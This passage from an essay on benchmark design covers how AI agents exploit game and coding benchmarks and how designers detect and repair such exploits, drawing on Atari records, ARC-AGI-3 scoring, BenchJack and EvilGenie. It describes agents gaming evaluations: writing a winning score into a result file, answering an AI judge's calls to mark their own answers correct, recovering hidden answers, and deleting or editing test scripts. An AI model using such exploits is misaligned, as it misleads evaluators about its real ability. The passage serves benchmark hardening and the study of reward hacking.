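*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) applies the same formula to human world records. Records were available for 58 of the paper's 61 games, and their median was about 4,400%. If random play scored 100 points in a game and the tester scored 1,100, a typical record would be 44,100. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of about 200% when the tester's score counted as 100%, but only 4.2% when the world record did. It beat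 the record in two games.

Time explains some of the gap. People set the records over several hours, while researchers usually stopped a program after 5 or 30 minutes. In games such as *Atlantis*, where the program never dies, it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. But more time helped little in a typical game. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, its median score was 2.35% of the record with a five-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit. The comparison also doesn't separate legitimate play from exploits, and some of the records may rely on tricks that the designers didn't intend.

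Programs such as Go-Explore have since done much better, but the warning about the human baseline still applies, because beating an average player gives little indication of how much higher a score could go.

A low baseline also makes exploits harder to detect. METR found many of o3's exploits by looking for unusually high scores. If the designer of a game benchmark flagged every score above ten times the tester's, this rule would flag a typical world record and miss some exploits. In *Bank Heist*, for example, Toromanoff and colleagues' program learned to collect the same reappearing bonus until time ran out, which earned steady points but a poor final score. Someone watching the game would have noticed the loop immediately, but someone who saw only the score could have taken the program for a weak honest player.

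Researchers can estimate a task's maximum score separately instead of relying on a tester to find it. Cole and colleagues set a ceiling for each of their 26 tasks. Six ceilings are exact answers, such as solving every puzzle in a set, and six are engineering limits, such as the fastest a chip could run a program. The others come from the best known results, reference solutions or targets chosen by the task's author. The researchers expect agents may exceed some of these, so a score above the ceiling could mean an exploit, an unusually good solution, or a ceiling that was too low.

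## Testing for exploits without relying on human hands

An unusually high score reveals an exploit only after an agent has used it. To deal with exploits earlier, a designer can limit the agent to actions a human could carry out, give human testers the agent's tools, or have agents search for exploits.

### Limits on speed

Limits on programs' speed became a public issue when programs began playing professionals at real-time games. In 2018, OpenAI lengthened the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its program for the team game *Dota 2*, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. In early 2019, DeepMind showed its program AlphaStar beating professionals at the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Some players objected that it had won fights with bursts of commands faster and more precise than any person could enter. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions in any five seconds.

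A reaction delay prevents quick responses to surprises, and a limit on actions prevents long stretches of rapid play, but neither prevents precise timing. An agent that can predict what comes next can schedule ten frame-perfect presses in advance, so a 200-millisecond delay doesn't affect them. Ten presses also fit within a limit of 22 actions per five seconds, which even allows all 22 in a single second if the agent does nothing for the next four.

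To remove that precision, the designer would have to make the timing of each press as unreliable as a person's. Sticky actions do a milder version of this.

### Action budgets in ARC-AGI-3

Speed doesn't matter in a turn-based game, so a designer can limit the number of actions instead. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, does this mainly through its scoring. Under the current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level earns

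score = (h/a)².

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level. The score for a level can't exceed 1.15.

The baseline used to be stricter. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 14 and an agent 20, the new rule would raise the agent's score from 25% to 49% without any change in how it played.

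The Decoder also reported a plan to stop agents at five times the human action count. An agent that finished at that limit would earn 4%. If people needed 20 actions, the agent would have 100, which gives it about a 1% chance of finding an exploit that works once in 10,000 actions. The limit is therefore a good defence against brute force inside the game.

The scoring rules do nothing to stop a short exploit. If a bug ended a 20-action level in two actions, the formula would give the agent 100 times the score of a typical person. The cap reduces that to 1.15 times, which is still more than an honest player earns for matching the baseline. The baseline also comes from a human trial, so it can't reflect a shortcut that no tester found.

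An agent can also search outside the game without using up actions, because tool calls and reasoning aren't counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model could run code. It simulated the games and wrote programs to search the simulations. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against the real game. If a level offers four moves per turn and takes 12 turns, there are about 17 million possible sequences. A simulation that tests a million a second can try them all in 17 seconds, and the agent then needs 12 counted actions to play the one that works.

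Such a simulation contains only the rules the agent has worked out, so searching it is unlikely to reveal an unknown bug in the real game. But it can make a known exploit much easier to set up, as a savestate would. The largest models aren't needed for this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run offline on an openly available model and save reusable scripts between short batches of actions. They scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard for the benchmark.

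### Results under a limit

People mostly use agents without these limits, so results obtained under them may be a poor guide to what an agent will do in practice. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a minimal set-up that let it keep notes, but it reached 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, has since reached 100% with the second kind of set-up.

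OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. A designer who had relied on the leaderboard would have thought the later levels were safe from the model.

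Limiting an agent's tools is more useful for comparing it with people. ARC Prize gives models and people the same game controls, doesn't let models run code by default, and reports results from the default and fuller set-ups separately. With the fuller set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This fairly compares how quickly each learns a game, but it doesn't show what the model could do to a game with every tool its users might give it.

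A limit also protects a task better if it is built into the task. If a game's server accepts only 100 actions from anyone, an agent faces the same limit during the test and afterwards.

### Giving testers the agent's tools

The designer can equip the tester with savestates, a memory viewer, scripts and unlimited retries instead of restricting the agent. The instructions also have to change, so that the tester lists every route they would take if effort didn't matter and then tries each one, rather than just finishing the task. This gives the tester permission to exploit the task and a reason to report routes that would normally seem too tedious to mention.

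Suppose a designer builds a small console game to test planning and runs it on an emulator. A courier carries a parcel through three rooms, which takes about 15 minutes. In the last room, clues show which of 64 lockers holds the exit key, and opening the wrong one ends the attempt. After the attempt, the scoring program reads the saved game to check that the parcel arrived.

In an ordinary pilot, two people each play for an hour with a controller. Both deliver the parcel without cheating, and one reports that the courier can throw it over the first wall. The designer raises the wall and would normally stop testing there.

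A third tester then spends a day with the tools. Before playing, the tester lists three routes: fight a guard until he drops a rare master key, guess lockers until one works, and leave the game running until its clock overflows. The tester finds two more by using the tools. While advancing the game one frame at a time, the tester sees the courier overlap a closing door and finds that four frame-perfect presses take him through it. In the emulator's folder, the tester also finds the saved game that the scoring program reads.

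| Route | With a controller | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Slip through the closing door | About 9 hours | A few minutes |
| Get the guard's key (1 in 5,000) | About 28 hours | About 8 minutes |
| Open the right locker without the clues | About 16 hours | Seconds, after finding its number in memory |
| Edit the saved game | Impossible | Two minutes |
| Let the clock overflow | 18 minutes, and nothing happens | Under a minute, and nothing happens |

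The first figure uses the average non-musician's timing, which gives one success in about 1,050 tries, at 30 seconds per try. Each try for the guard's key takes 20 seconds by hand and a tenth of a second by script. Guessing the locker takes an average of 64 attempts, at 15 minutes each, if the key moves each time. To find the locker's number in memory, the tester solves the clues in five separate games and looks for a byte that matched the right locker every time.

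The session adds four exploits to the one from the pilot. It also rules out the clock as an exploit, which an ordinary tester could have checked but probably wouldn't have waited for. Not all four will matter for every agent. An agent that gets only screenshots and a controller can't read the memory or edit the saved game, so the designer doesn't need to fix those two exploits.

The evidence that such sessions work is mostly indirect. Speedrunners found many exploits with these tools before anyone could perform them by hand, and Crucible users who automated some of their attempts solved more challenges. But speedrunners spend years on a single game, and Crucible users chose their own methods, so neither case shows how many exploits a day with the tools would add to a pilot test. A designer could measure this by running a planted-exploit study like the one suggested earlier and giving the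 tools to a random half of the testers.

### Agents as testers

BenchJack, an auditing program by Wang and colleagues, uses a coding agent to search for exploits (Claude Code in their study). The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, especially where the scoring program reads anything that a tested agent could change. It then checks for eight kinds of flaws, such as answers stored where the tested agent can reach them, and lists what it finds. Finally, it builds an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it to raise the score. It is not allowed to alter the benchmark beforehand.

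The May 2026 audit of ten benchmarks reported the 219 flaws and the near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks mentioned earlier. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. The scores are much better supported than the 219 flaws. The flaws come from a list that the agent wrote and was instructed to mark as unverified, and the paper describes no human check of them. The scores came from running one exploit per benchmark. Each exploit combined at most a few flaws, so most of the 219 were probably never tested individually.

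Some of the exploits also relied on access that a tested model might not have. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the program standing in for the model also answered the calls meant for an AI judge and marked its own answers correct. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, the exploit downloaded the original public data and repeated the benchmark's random split to recover the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may find some of the exploits hard to create, and that the study doesn't show models using them in normal runs.

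Still, several exploits were simple enough for almost any agent. On FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, the agent could write a winning score into the file the benchmark read the result from. This would be just as easy for a human programmer, as would copying the leaked fixes on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again on the repaired version. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones.

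| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | After one repair |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Many of the failed repairs blocked a particular trick but left its cause in place. On SkillsBench, the repair deleted suspicious programs smaller than four kilobytes, so the new exploit padded its programs with comments to exceed that size. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an agent could pass some impossible tasks by immediately declaring them impossible. The repair required three other actions first, so the new exploit waited three times before declaring the task impossible.

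The repairs held up best where the scoring program read results produced outside the agent's workspace. If the agent and the scoring program shared a workspace, the agent could tamper with almost anything the repair added, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

They continued the loop for the first four benchmarks in the table. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is a good result, but these were the four where the first repair had worked best, and two were already below 10%. Zero means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so a different model might find exploits that it missed.

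A repair can also damage a task. One change to OSWorld gives an automatic zero on tasks whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls. That stops the exploit, but an honest solution would apparently get zero too. The paper doesn't report testing whether honest agents could still pass the repaired tasks. A designer who uses such a loop should run known good solutions after every round.

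### Checking suspicious runs

An agent that searches for exploits can produce more suspicious cases than people can easily review. *EvilGenie* compared three ways of sorting them: hidden tests, checks for changes to the test files, and AI judges that read the solutions. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. People then reviewed the runs that these methods flagged.

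Hidden tests should catch a program that only memorises the visible answers. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, seven were reward hacking and three were crude rules that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests missed some bad solutions, including three crude rules that passed every test.

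The results of checking for changed files were also easy to misread. The Gemini agent deleted the test script in five runs, but only after its solutions had passed, so it gained nothing. In another run it edited the script, but its solution was correct under the original version.

The AI judges did best. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed none of the known cases. On the nine problems where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two known cases. But the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and people only spot-checked the runs that nothing had flagged, so the judges may have missed others. The programs were also short and self-contained, and the paper notes that other researchers had less success with AI judges on larger projects.

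Running an exploit that an agent has deliberately built is more reliable than asking a judge about it. If a program that does none of the work gets full marks, the scoring is broken. Judges are more useful for ordinary runs, where someone has to decide whether a high score was honestly earned.

### Costs and blind spots

Basing an action budget on human play requires a human trial first. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 per session, or $57,500 if each attended once, plus $5 for every game completed. In the courier game, a tight budget would block the thousands of fights needed for the guard's key. It would still allow the four well-timed presses and any exploit that uses the memory or the saved game.

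The day with the tools costs $240 at $30 an hour, or $24,000 for 100 different tasks. The real price would probably be higher, because few people know how to search a game's memory. Only this approach, of the three, found the closing door, but that depended on the tester looking at the right frame, and another tester might have spent the day on the guard.

Wang and colleagues warn that audits of large benchmarks can be expensive, but give no figure. One audit can cover many tasks if they share a scoring program, which a human tester working through one task at a time can't do. In the courier game, BenchJack would very likely find the saved game. It would probably miss the door, because its eight categories cover answers, permissions and scoring, but not timing or luck inside a game.

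The million-point bug in *Q\*bert* could escape all three. Triggering it took no unusual speed, no tester would have thought to list it, and the game really awarded the score. A program that plays thousands of games and keeps whatever scores well is more likely to find such a bug, though someone would still have to watch the recording to tell the exploit from skilful play.
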